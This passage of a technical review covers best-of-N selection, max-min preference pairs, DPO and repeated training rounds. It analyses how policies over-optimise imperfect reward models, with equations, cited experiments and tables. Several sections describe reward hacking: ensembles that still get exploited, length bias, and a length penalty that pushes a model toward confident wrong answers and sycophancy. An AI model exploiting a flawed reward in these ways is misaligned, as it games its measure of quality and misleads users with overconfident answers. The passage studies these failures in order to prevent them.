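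Randomising N does not prevent over-optimisation either. Khalaf and colleagues sampled 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, selected among them with small proxy reward models, and measured true quality with a larger one. When quality fell at large N, it did so whether N was fixed or random. Tuning either method brought quality back to its peak, and soft selection with a tuned β reached the peak without the later decline. When selecting with a proxy lowered true quality throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy and returned an ordinary sample.

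### Penalties for unusual responses

Some rules use information about the response as well as its score. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, favour responses that resemble the other samples. A separate model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning. The program calculates each response's average similarity to the whole group, then selects the response with the highest value of

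score + β · (average similarity to the N samples)

An atypical response needs a much higher score to be selected. Setting β to zero gives ordinary best-of-N, while a very large β makes the rule select the most typical response regardless of score.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes this version as regularisation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, given a chosen distance between responses. It also describes a version that uses KL divergence and in practice penalises responses that are unlikely under the base policy.

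Jinnai and colleagues found that a KL penalty mostly did not improve on best-of-N. Probability is a crude measure of how unusual a response is. Their KL values for 128 responses to a single question ranged from 627 to 5,870, and two sentences with the same meaning can have very different probabilities. A similarity measure treats such sentences as nearly identical.

The tests of the similarity rule used two language models and three proxy reward models, with up to 128 samples per prompt. The proxies were weak. On one dataset, their rank correlations with the gold reward model were only 0.32 to 0.40. The rule achieved higher gold scores than best-of-N in most settings, even though its proxy scores were lower.

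The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the task, so it needs tuning. About ten prompts with gold scores were enough to find a good value. The rule is also weak on hard problems, because when most samples make the same mistake, a correct answer looks unusual and receives less credit.

### Several reward models

Another option is to score every response with several reward models and combine the scores. Averaging them reduces the effect of one model's mistake, and taking the minimum means that a response can be selected only if every model scores it highly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) reported that such ensembles help reduce over-optimisation.

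Ensembles of reward models work only if their members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles for selecting answers and as the reward in reinforcement learning. They did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some kinds of reward hacking remained, because all the members had similar patterns of error.

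Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) calculate how much shared errors can matter in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. In their example, several equally good scorers each choose between a right and a wrong answer, and their score gaps are normally distributed. If each scorer is right 84% of the time and their errors are unrelated, summing five scorers' scores gives the right answer 98.7% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers reach only 90.2%, and even an unlimited number would reach only 92.1%.

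### Temper and tilt

Wang and colleagues combine a penalty for unlikely responses with an adjustable level of trust in the reward model. Each of the N samples receives the value

(α − 1) · log π₀(y | x) + w · r(x, y)

The program then makes a weighted draw, as in soft selection, or takes the response with the highest value. "Tempering" refers to α, where values above 1 favour responses that are likely under the base policy. "Tilting" refers to w, which sets how strongly the reward model's score counts. With α = 1, the method reduces to soft selection.

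A program finds good values for both settings from a small set of questions with known answers. In one test, Wang and colleagues paired a model that answers multiple-choice science questions with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. The answering model was right 63.4% of the time when sampling normally. As the reward model's accuracy fell, the calibrated method relied on it less. Below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, w became negative, so a high score counted against an answer.

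The method can include several scorers, each with its own weight. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues used four small language models as scorers. Each model's score for an answer was the average log probability it gave to the answer's tokens. They set the weights with 200 questions and tested the method on the remaining 1,119. The table shows accuracy averaged over N from 20 to 200, with the best-performing version of best-of-N for comparison.

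| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best-of-N | Calibrated weighted draw | Calibrated top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Taking the top choice after calibration beat best-of-N by 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models, but not for Phi-3.5-mini. When Gemma or Qwen2 wrote the answers, Phi-3.5-mini's score had by far the largest weight, so much of the gain over a single sample probably came from having a stronger model judge the answers. The experiment did not use a reward model trained on preferences, so it does not measure how well the method handles the usual biases of such models.

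### One false score under different rules

The five responses about the Moon show how these rules differ. Responses A, B and D are correct, C confidently makes the error about the Earth's shadow, and E lists Moon landings. Suppose the reward model scores C at 3.0 instead of 0.9, and the other scores stay at 2.1 for A, 1.4 for B, 0.3 for D and −1.2 for E.

Best-of-5 now returns C. Soft selection with β = 1 gives C a weight of e³, or 20.1, out of a total of 34.0, so it returns C 59% of the time. The chi-squared rule with β = 1 has a cut-off of 0.5 and gives weights of 2.5 to C, 1.6 to A and 0.9 to B. These add up to 5, an average of 1 across the five responses. The rule returns C half the time and never returns D or E.

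A second reward model scores responses A to E at 1.8, 1.5, 0.4, 0.9 and −1.0, respectively. The lower of C's two scores is 0.4, while the lower of A's is 1.8, so choosing the response with the highest minimum score returns A. The table shows how often each rule returns a correct response when C is overrated and when it has its original score.

| Rule | C scores 3.0 | C scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0% | 100% |
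| Soft selection, β = 1 | 40% | 83% |
| Chi-squared rule, β = 1 | 50% | 80.5% |
| Random choice from the top two | 50% | 100% |
| Highest minimum of two reward models | 100% | 100% |

Soft selection raises accuracy by 40 points when the reward model overrates C and lowers it by 17 when it does not. If all prompts were like these two, soft selection would improve overall accuracy only when the reward model overrated C on more than about 30% of them. Choosing at random from the top two doesn't lower accuracy with the original scores, but only because A and B are both correct.

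With C overrated, a random sample would be correct 60% of the time, which is better than any rule here that uses only the first reward model. Those rules limit the damage from a false score but cannot detect it. The second reward model can help detect it, provided that it does not also overrate C. If it gave C a score of 2.8, the minimum rule would also select C.

### Evidence from preference data

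In the work described here, only Jinnai and colleagues tested their rule, the similarity rule, on preference pairs. The work on the chi-squared rule, the top-fraction rule, soft selection, tuned or random N, and temper-and-tilt covers only answers to users. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with ensembles, but they used reinforcement learning, not selected pairs.

Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using 9,690 general instructions and 5,000 prompts each for helpfulness and harmlessness. They built two versions of the preference data, choosing the response with the highest proxy score in one and the response selected by the similarity rule in the other. Both versions used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. They trained models on the pairs with DPO and evaluated the results with a separate gold reward model,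 averaging over three runs.

Models trained on the similarity rule's choices had higher gold scores than models trained on ordinary best-of-N choices. Both did significantly better than models trained on pairs from only two samples. Jinnai and colleagues suggest that the similarity rule helped because the chosen responses were better and more typical of what the policy already generated.

The experiment did not test using a less extreme rejected response, a change that made a large difference in Xiao and colleagues' tests of max-min pairing. It is therefore unclear how much the similarity rule would add to a method that already avoids the lowest-scoring response. Pace and colleagues' removal of unlikely pairs, described earlier, is related evidence, but they used the remaining pairs to train a reward model instead of a policy.

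A developer building a dataset can also discard pairs if a second reward model disagrees with the label, much as Djuhera and colleagues did with public datasets. This may remove many of the difficult prompts, but it keeps some false labels out of the training data.

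## How training on selected pairs moves the model away from its base policy

A policy trained on best-of-N pairs can move much further from its base policy than the best-of-N distribution π_N, which the chosen responses follow. The KL divergence of π_N from the base policy is at most 0.81 nats for N = 5 and 3.17 nats for N = 64. DPO can push the policy past that distance because its loss keeps falling as the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses widens, and it does not train the policy to copy the chosen ones.

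### Selection distance and training distance

Fine-tuning on the winners stops moving the policy once it matches π_N, because the updates then cancel out on average. The DPO update for one pair is proportional to

β · σ(−β · gap) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

∇ denotes the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. The gap is again the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss. The factor σ(−β · gap) starts at one half and shrinks as the gap widens, but it never reaches zero.

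*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states as a rule that DPO pushes up a response's probability if the response wins its pairs more often than the current policy implies. The chosen response in a max-min pair always wins, so DPO keeps pushing its probability up indefinitely.

The average gap between the best and worst samples is 8.3 under π_N with N = 5. When a policy reaches that gap, the DPO update still has 61% of its initial strength with β = 0.1, and 96% with β = 0.01. It falls to a tenth of its initial strength only at a gap of about 29 with β = 0.1, or 290 with β = 0.01. The learning rate and the number of updates therefore limit how far the model moves from its base policy at least as much as β does.

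The gap covers only two responses per prompt, so it is not a KL divergence, but measured KL divergences are also large. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using a fixed dataset of pairs labelled by a gold reward model. With β = 0.01, their more cautious version of DPO settled about 30 nats from the base policy, and standard DPO drifted well beyond that. Best-of-N would need nearly 40 trillion samples per prompt to move about 30 nats. Choosing the better of two base responses moves the distribution of chosen responses 0.19 nats from the base policy.

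### Why both responses can become less likely

DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely, because its loss depends only on how much the probability of one changes relative to the other. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Halving the chosen response's probability and cutting the rejected one's to a twentieth lowers the loss exactly as much as making the chosen response ten times as likely and leaving the rejected one unchanged.

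The fall happens because all responses share the model's parameters. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log probabilities. After one small DPO update,

change in log π(y⁺ | x) ∝ ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ∝ g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

The product g⁺ · g⁻ measures how much the two gradients overlap. Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2 and their product is 1.6. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by −0.6 and that of the rejected response by −2.4. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities widens by 1.8.

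Training lowers the probability of the chosen response when the two responses are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured a drop in the average log probability of both responses on a test set and identifies their similarity as an important cause. Best-of-N pairs are vulnerable to this because both responses come from the same model and may share much of their wording.

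*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains why the rejected response tends to dominate. The logarithm is steeper at low probabilities, so lowering a response's probability from 2% to 1% changes its logarithm by 0.69, while raising it from 2% to 3% changes it by 0.41. The imbalance grows as the rejected response becomes rarer.

### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely, and the loss does not determine which ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses and two contradictory pairs. The first response is preferred to the second in one pair, and the second to the first in the other. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two responses minimises the loss, but so does a policy that always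 writes the third response, which is in neither pair.

When a small network was trained on a single preference between two short sequences of actions, DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, often to just a few of them. The results varied a lot between runs, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine which sequences gain probability.

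A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not always a bad sign. In the usual recipe for a fixed dataset, developers first fine-tune the base policy on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble its own samples. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average of log [ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] is then about −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which becomes negative as soon as π moves away from π₀. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as this average fell, and dropped only later.

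With best-of-N pairs, the same fall means something else. The chosen responses come from π_N, so the average is

KL(π_N ‖ π₀) − KL(π_N ‖ π)

A policy that copied best-of-5 perfectly would have an average log-probability ratio to the base policy of +0.81 on the selected responses. A negative average means the policy gives those responses less probability, on a log scale, than the base policy did. It may still write better responses, but it is no longer approximating best-of-N. A developer can measure this average on held-out pairs without sampling new responses.

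### Adding a likelihood term

The direct remedy is to reward the policy for keeping the chosen response likely. Pang and colleagues added a term to DPO that does this. Its gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of α divided by the number of tokens in the response. For a 200-token response and α = 1, this weight is 0.005. DPO's own initial weight on the chosen response is the same at β = 0.01 and ten times as large at β = 0.1. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, but the added term's weight stays constant.

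The likelihood term helped on maths problems, but it did not prevent over-optimisation in the summarisation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. With β = 0.01, the win rate of DPO with the term peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, as it did for standard DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred responses from the model trained with the term to the dataset's chosen responses 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for standard DPO. The term keeps one response per prompt likely, but it doesn't limit how the probabilities of other responses change.

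Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the way DPO restrains drift. While the gap is small, the loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) · gap + (β²/8) · gap²

The middle term widens the gap and the squared term limits it. If both responses are sampled from the current policy, the squared term pulls the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. If they are sampled from the base policy, this holds only while the two policies are close. As the policies move apart, the squared term restrains the current policy on responses typical of the base policy, but not on those it now produces. In a toy problem with four possible responses, when β was small, the pull of the squared term sometimes pointed away from that of the KL penalty.

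When N is above 2, best-of-N pairs match the policy's distribution only imperfectly, even at the start of training, because each pair contains the best and worst of N samples rather than two samples drawn at random.

A more cautious version of DPO weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write its two responses, relative to the base policy, and caps the weight. Pairs whose responses have become much less likely then count for little, which has an effect similar to stopping training early. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, this version raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0%.

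### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues showed experimentally that DPO over-optimises even when it learns directly from human comparisons instead of maximising a reward model's score. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed dataset of 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap at a fixed margin, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with those in the dataset.

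For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the base policy grew. With d as the square root of that divergence, the results fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d)

This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact law.

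With a small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of the data, or about 180 updates, and then got worse as the divergence grew. No run had used any pair twice by then, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and showed over-optimisation almost immediately. IPO, which sets a target for the gap, drifted less at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation.

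Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor how accurately the policy's implicit reward ranked pairs predicted the win rate. To detect a decline in win rate, a developer has to sample responses from the policy during training and judge them.

The same pattern appeared two years later in a newer model trained for longer. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a fixed dataset of Reddit summaries with β = 0.01. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's, for DPO and two alternatives.

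| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen responses that DPO made less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in every later pass. Pipano and colleagues offer an explanation by proving that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises drift only on responses in the dataset. A response's contribution to this KL penalty is proportional to t · log t, where t is its new probability divided by its base probability. This is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 37%. The best policy under the weaker objective therefore cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its base probability, provided some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition almost always holds for max-min pairing, because the policy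 could write something that scores higher than the best of N.

SquaredPO, the paper's alternative loss, uses a penalty that is lowest at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. Chosen responses still became less likely, but the drop was smaller, and only 4.21% of those that became less likely in the first pass continued to do so. The win rate stayed level and never rose much above 50%, so this experiment shows more that SquaredPO keeps the model from getting worse than that it makes the model better. χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, had intermediate results.

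All of these win rates come from fixed datasets. The closest evidence on best-of-N pairs comes from an experiment by Gui and colleagues. A model trained with DPO on the best and worst of eight samples could match their method's win rate only by moving much further from the base policy.

### How selection and training amplify a preference for length

Length shows how a small bias in the scorer can grow at each step. Suppose that the base policy's responses have a standard deviation of 100 tokens in length, and that score and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2. Max-min pairing then produces these differences:

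| N | Average extra length of the chosen response | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 tokens | 56% |
| 5 | 47 tokens | 63% |
| 64 | 94 tokens | 75% |

The scorer's bias is the same in every row, but stronger selection makes the resulting pattern clearer. A policy that copied the best of 64 would write 47 more tokens on average. DPO can increase length further because it learns the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected responses, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings. Many other differences vary from pair to pair and partly cancel out, but a consistent difference in length adds up.

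Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, measured the growth in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They first trained it with DPO on 10,000 fixed pairs, then ran four rounds, each with 5,000 new prompts and two samples per prompt, which is the weakest possible selection. In the standard version, a reward model labelled the pairs. The table shows the average response length and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

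| Training | Length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 901 | 7.6% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| Four rounds, reward-model labels | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| The same, with a length penalty on the scores | 1,689 | 12.2% |
| The same, with a length term in the loss | 1,613 | 13.1% |
| Four rounds, labels from the policy's implicit reward | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| Feature preservation, labels from the implicit reward | 1,187 | 15.2% |

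The penalty on the scores shortened responses by about 1% and the length term by 6%. Strengthening the penalty on the scores did not reliably shorten responses, since the strongest of three such penalties in the first round produced slightly longer responses than no penalty.

Feature preservation controls what the pairs contain instead of penalising length. GPT-4o identifies the features that seem to explain human choices, such as clarity, a formal tone or depth. A classifier then assigns features to new prompts in the same proportions as in the human data, and the method turns them into instructions for the policy. Using these instructions from the start kept responses to 1,135 characters after DPO on the fixed pairs, and the four rounds added only 52 more.

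The gain in win rate is less certain than the reduction in length. Over three repetitions, the self-labelling method averaged a win rate of 14.6% with feature preservation and 13.2% without it. Feature preservation also needs a strong outside model to identify the features and write the instructions.

Length is only one of the features that training can exaggerate, and regularising it did not prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length term to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and at small divergences it was lower than without the term. The length-regularised version that Nguyen and colleagues tested also declined at β = 0.01.

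Correcting a reward model for length bias may not keep that bias out of the trained policy. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) labelled pairs with ArmoRM, which was trained with a correction for length. In the policies trained with DPO and SimPO, the implicit reward still rose with response length. The trend was as strong with SimPO as with DPO, although SimPO produced shorter responses overall. It was much weaker with two methods that use the reward scores themselves.

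QRPO gives every response its own target instead of widening the gap between two responses. The target for log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] is u/β minus a known constant, where u is the response's reward quantile. With β = 0.1, the top response should become about ten times as likely as under π₀ and a middling one about a fifteenth as likely, and training does not push the ratios past these targets. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that DPO and SimPO bring the length bias back because they reduce the scores to wins and losses. Their experiments included pairs of the best and worst of six samples, but on the dataset used for this comparison, most methods did best with fixed responses from a stronger model, so the finding about length bias may not carry over to best-of-N pairs.

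### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A length penalty can shorten responses as intended but also make them less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. As they increased the penalty from zero to its highest setting, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct.

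They call this reward bias substitution, because removing one bias from the reward shifts optimisation to another. Dropping expressions of doubt improves the penalised score both because it shortens the answer and because reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, which rules out reinforcement learning alone as the cause. With the penalty, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

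Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-N selection to re-test a published correction that adjusts scores for length. Across all AlpacaEval responses and five reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four most recent reward models now scored shorter ones higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, the correction lowered best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

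For preference pairs, the correlation within each prompt matters most, because max-min pairing compares only responses to the same prompt. In the Moon example, overcorrecting for length could rank the correct four-paragraph answer below the short, confident, wrong answer about the Earth's shadow.

Neither experiment trained a policy with DPO, so the size of the effect on best-of-N pairs is unknown. Lamparth and colleagues prove that test scores on a fixed set of responses are not enough to predict whether a correction will succeed, because the outcome also depends on the base policy. They recommend testing with best-of-N or a short training run on at least two base policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. Developers building preference pairs can start by comparing these features in the chosen and rejected responses,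 but they still need the short training run, because DPO can turn a small average difference into a large one.

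## What happens over repeated rounds

Selection compounds over repeated rounds because each round samples from a policy that earlier rounds have already moved towards high scores. Several rounds with a small N can select as strongly as one round with a very large N, with much less compute. They can also push the policy just as far past the point where true quality peaks.

### How small rounds add up

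Suppose that training makes the policy match the best-of-N distribution exactly, that the same reward model scores every round, and that no two responses have the same score. Let u be a response's reward quantile under the original base policy. After one round, a response from the trained policy has a quantile below t with probability t^N. Selecting the best of N again raises this probability to the power N, which gives t^(N²). After k rounds,

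P(u < t) = t^(N^k)

If each round trains the policy to match its own best-of-N distribution exactly, and the reward model stays the same, then after k rounds the policy has the best-of-N^k distribution of the original policy. A knockout tournament works the same way, since the best of eight group winners, each the best of eight, is the best of 64.

Three rounds with N = 8 therefore match best-of-512, using 24 samples per prompt. By the earlier compute estimate, sampling, scoring and training take 144LP operations per prompt over the three rounds, compared with 2,064LP for one round with N = 512.

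The table shows how quickly selection builds up over repeated rounds with N = 8. The last two columns use Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula for true quality, with the same illustrative coefficients as before (a = 1, and b = 0.2 or 0.4).

| Rounds | Equivalent N | Samples per prompt | KL (nats) | Gain with b = 0.2 | Gain with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
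| 2 | 64 | 16 | 3.17 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 512 | 24 | 5.24 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 32 | 7.32 | 1.24 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 40 | 9.40 | 1.19 | −0.69 |

With the worse reward model, the second round already lowers true quality, and the fourth leaves the policy worse than the original. Four rounds with eight responses per prompt look modest, but few developers would sample 4,096 (8⁴) responses per prompt without considering over-optimisation.

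For a fixed number of samples, many small rounds select more strongly than a few large ones. For example, eight rounds of best-of-3 use 24 samples per prompt but select as strongly as one round of best-of-6,561.

Sessa and colleagues built the iterative version of BOND on this identity and tested it on a summarisation task. They trained a policy to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 samples from a copy of itself, and refreshed the copy every 1,000 steps. The comparison policies imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 from the original model and soon stopped improving, while the iterative ones kept gaining reward. At equal KL divergence, both kinds reached about the same reward, as the identity predicts.

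This test measured reward with the same reward model that the training optimised, so the results do not show where true quality peaked. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that the developer does not have to choose a large N in advance, but nothing in the method stops training at a good N.

Real training departs from the identity. A policy trained on a limited set of prompts only approximates the best-of-N distribution on new ones, which weakens the compounding. Further rounds also change little when the few highest-scoring responses are already common. DPO, however, can push the policy further than the identity implies, as it can in a single round. The equivalent N therefore indicates how fast selection can build up, but it does not predict where a DPO run will end.

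### Where repeated selection leads

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a softer form of repeated selection, with image generators as the main example. A user picks one of K samples with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the sample's reward score, and the next model trains only on the picks. The paper proves that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Over repeated rounds, the model therefore converges to producing only the highest-scoring outputs.

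For very large K, t rounds of this process give the best policy for the KL-regularised objective with β = 1/t, so the penalty after three rounds is a third as strong as after one. The penalty weakens much faster with ordinary best-of-N. With log u as the reward, k rounds of best-of-N correspond to a penalty of 1/(N^k − 1). For N = 8, this falls from 1/7 after one round to 1/511 after three.

Adding responses from the original model to each round's training data limits the drift. If half of the data come from the original model and the policy learns the mixture exactly, every response keeps at least half its original probability. KL(π₀ ‖ π) then stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many rounds follow. Ferbach and colleagues prove that average reward still ends up higher than at the start. These results assume that the model imitates its training data, as in fine-tuning on winners, so they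 do not cover DPO.

A pull towards the original model can also act on the probabilities themselves, much as a KL penalty does. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, study policies of this kind. In a simple version, the next policy is proportional to

(best-of-N from the current policy)^α · (original policy)^(1 − α)

If the current policy equals best-of-M from the original, the next one equals best-of-M′, where

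M′ = 1 + α(NM − 1)

With N = 8, repeated rounds settle at M = 4.5 when α = 0.1 and at M = 22 when α = 0.12. If α is 1/8 or more, M grows without limit, so a weak pull towards the original model slows the drift but does not stop it. Yang, Mei and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, such a process converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for a high win rate and each is penalised for drifting.

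### Freezing or retraining the reward model

A frozen reward model becomes less informative from round to round, even if its errors are random. Suppose again that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Score and quality then have a correlation of 0.71 among the base policy's responses. If training reproduces the best-of-8 distribution exactly, the correlation among the trained policy's responses falls to 0.52 after one round and 0.41 after two. Selection leaves responses with similarly high scores, so differences in score explain less of the variation in quality.

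Errors can be much larger on responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The training data compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the standard loss is lowest if the third response scores infinitely higher than the first, and a policy trained on these scores will always write the third.

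New comparisons can correct such a mistake as long as the policy still generates both responses. If the third response won the original comparison, ten more comparisons would put the first response back ahead about 90% of the time. A frozen reward model would repeat the mistake in every round.

Gao and colleagues used their single-round law for reinforcement learning, R = d · (a − b · log d), to predict the benefit of retraining. They split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model for every round. Adding up the gains gives

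R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The k rounds therefore add b · d · log k to the gold reward. With b = 0.2 and d = 5, two rounds add 0.69 and four rounds add 1.39, so doubling the number of rounds always adds 0.69. The coefficient a reflects the losses from ordinary random error, which retraining does not recover.

The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and that the distances d, which are square roots of KL divergences, add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail once the rounds became too short. Under exact best-of-N, the distances do not add up. With N = 8, each round covers a distance of 1.10, so three rounds would total 3.29, but the policy ends up only 2.29 from the original. The formula therefore does not apply directly to best-of-N pairs.

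### A four-round test of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining directly. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. They then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

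In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive gold score at those distances. Training the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of this advantage probably comes from having more data, since the pool is four times as large by the last round. However, a proxy trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than the first-round proxy, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same.

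Averaging the proxies' scores or parameters across rounds worked about as well as using only the newest proxy. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest gave results close to those from pooling the data.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust choice. When training continued from the latest policy, over-optimisation in the early rounds was hard to undo, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting between the latest policy and the model that policy was trained from gave steady improvement on average, but the most over-optimised runs did not recover.

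Gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' prediction, in which log k grows slowly, although Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula to their results.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about best-of-N pairs. Each pair consisted of two random samples, and PPO training moved the policy hundreds of nats from its starting point. A trusted model also labelled new comparisons in every round, whereas max-min pairing with a frozen reward model lacks this correction. The result about restarting may still matter for iterative DPO, which normally continues training from the latest policy. A developer could instead sample from the latest policy and train the original model on the resulting pairs.

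*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far. To allow for the reward model's remaining errors, the policy is trained to improve on the previous round's policy under the least favourable reward model that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. For each new comparison, one response comes from the previous policy and the other from an exploratory policy that favours responses unlike those already compared.

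Jia proves that the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. The proof assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features and that the new labels reflect that reward. The method outperformed the alternatives on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

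### Fixed and updated reference models

Developers using iterative DPO must also choose the reference model in the loss. It can remain the original model or become the latest policy at the start of each round, as in the recipes of Pang and colleagues and *Humanline*. If every round reached the best policy for the KL-regularised objective, a fixed reference would give each round the same target, proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). More rounds would only bring the policy closer to it. With an updated reference, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

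π_k(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( k · r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Three rounds with β = 0.1 then have the same target as one round with β = 0.033.

DPO on max-min pairs does not settle at this target, but the reference still affects how strongly each pair changes the policy. Suppose the log-probability gap between the two responses in a new pair is already 30 relative to the original model. With β = 0.1, the factor σ(−β · gap) in the DPO update is 0.05. If the latest policy becomes the reference, the gap starts at zero and the factor at 0.5, so the first update on this pair is about ten times as strong.

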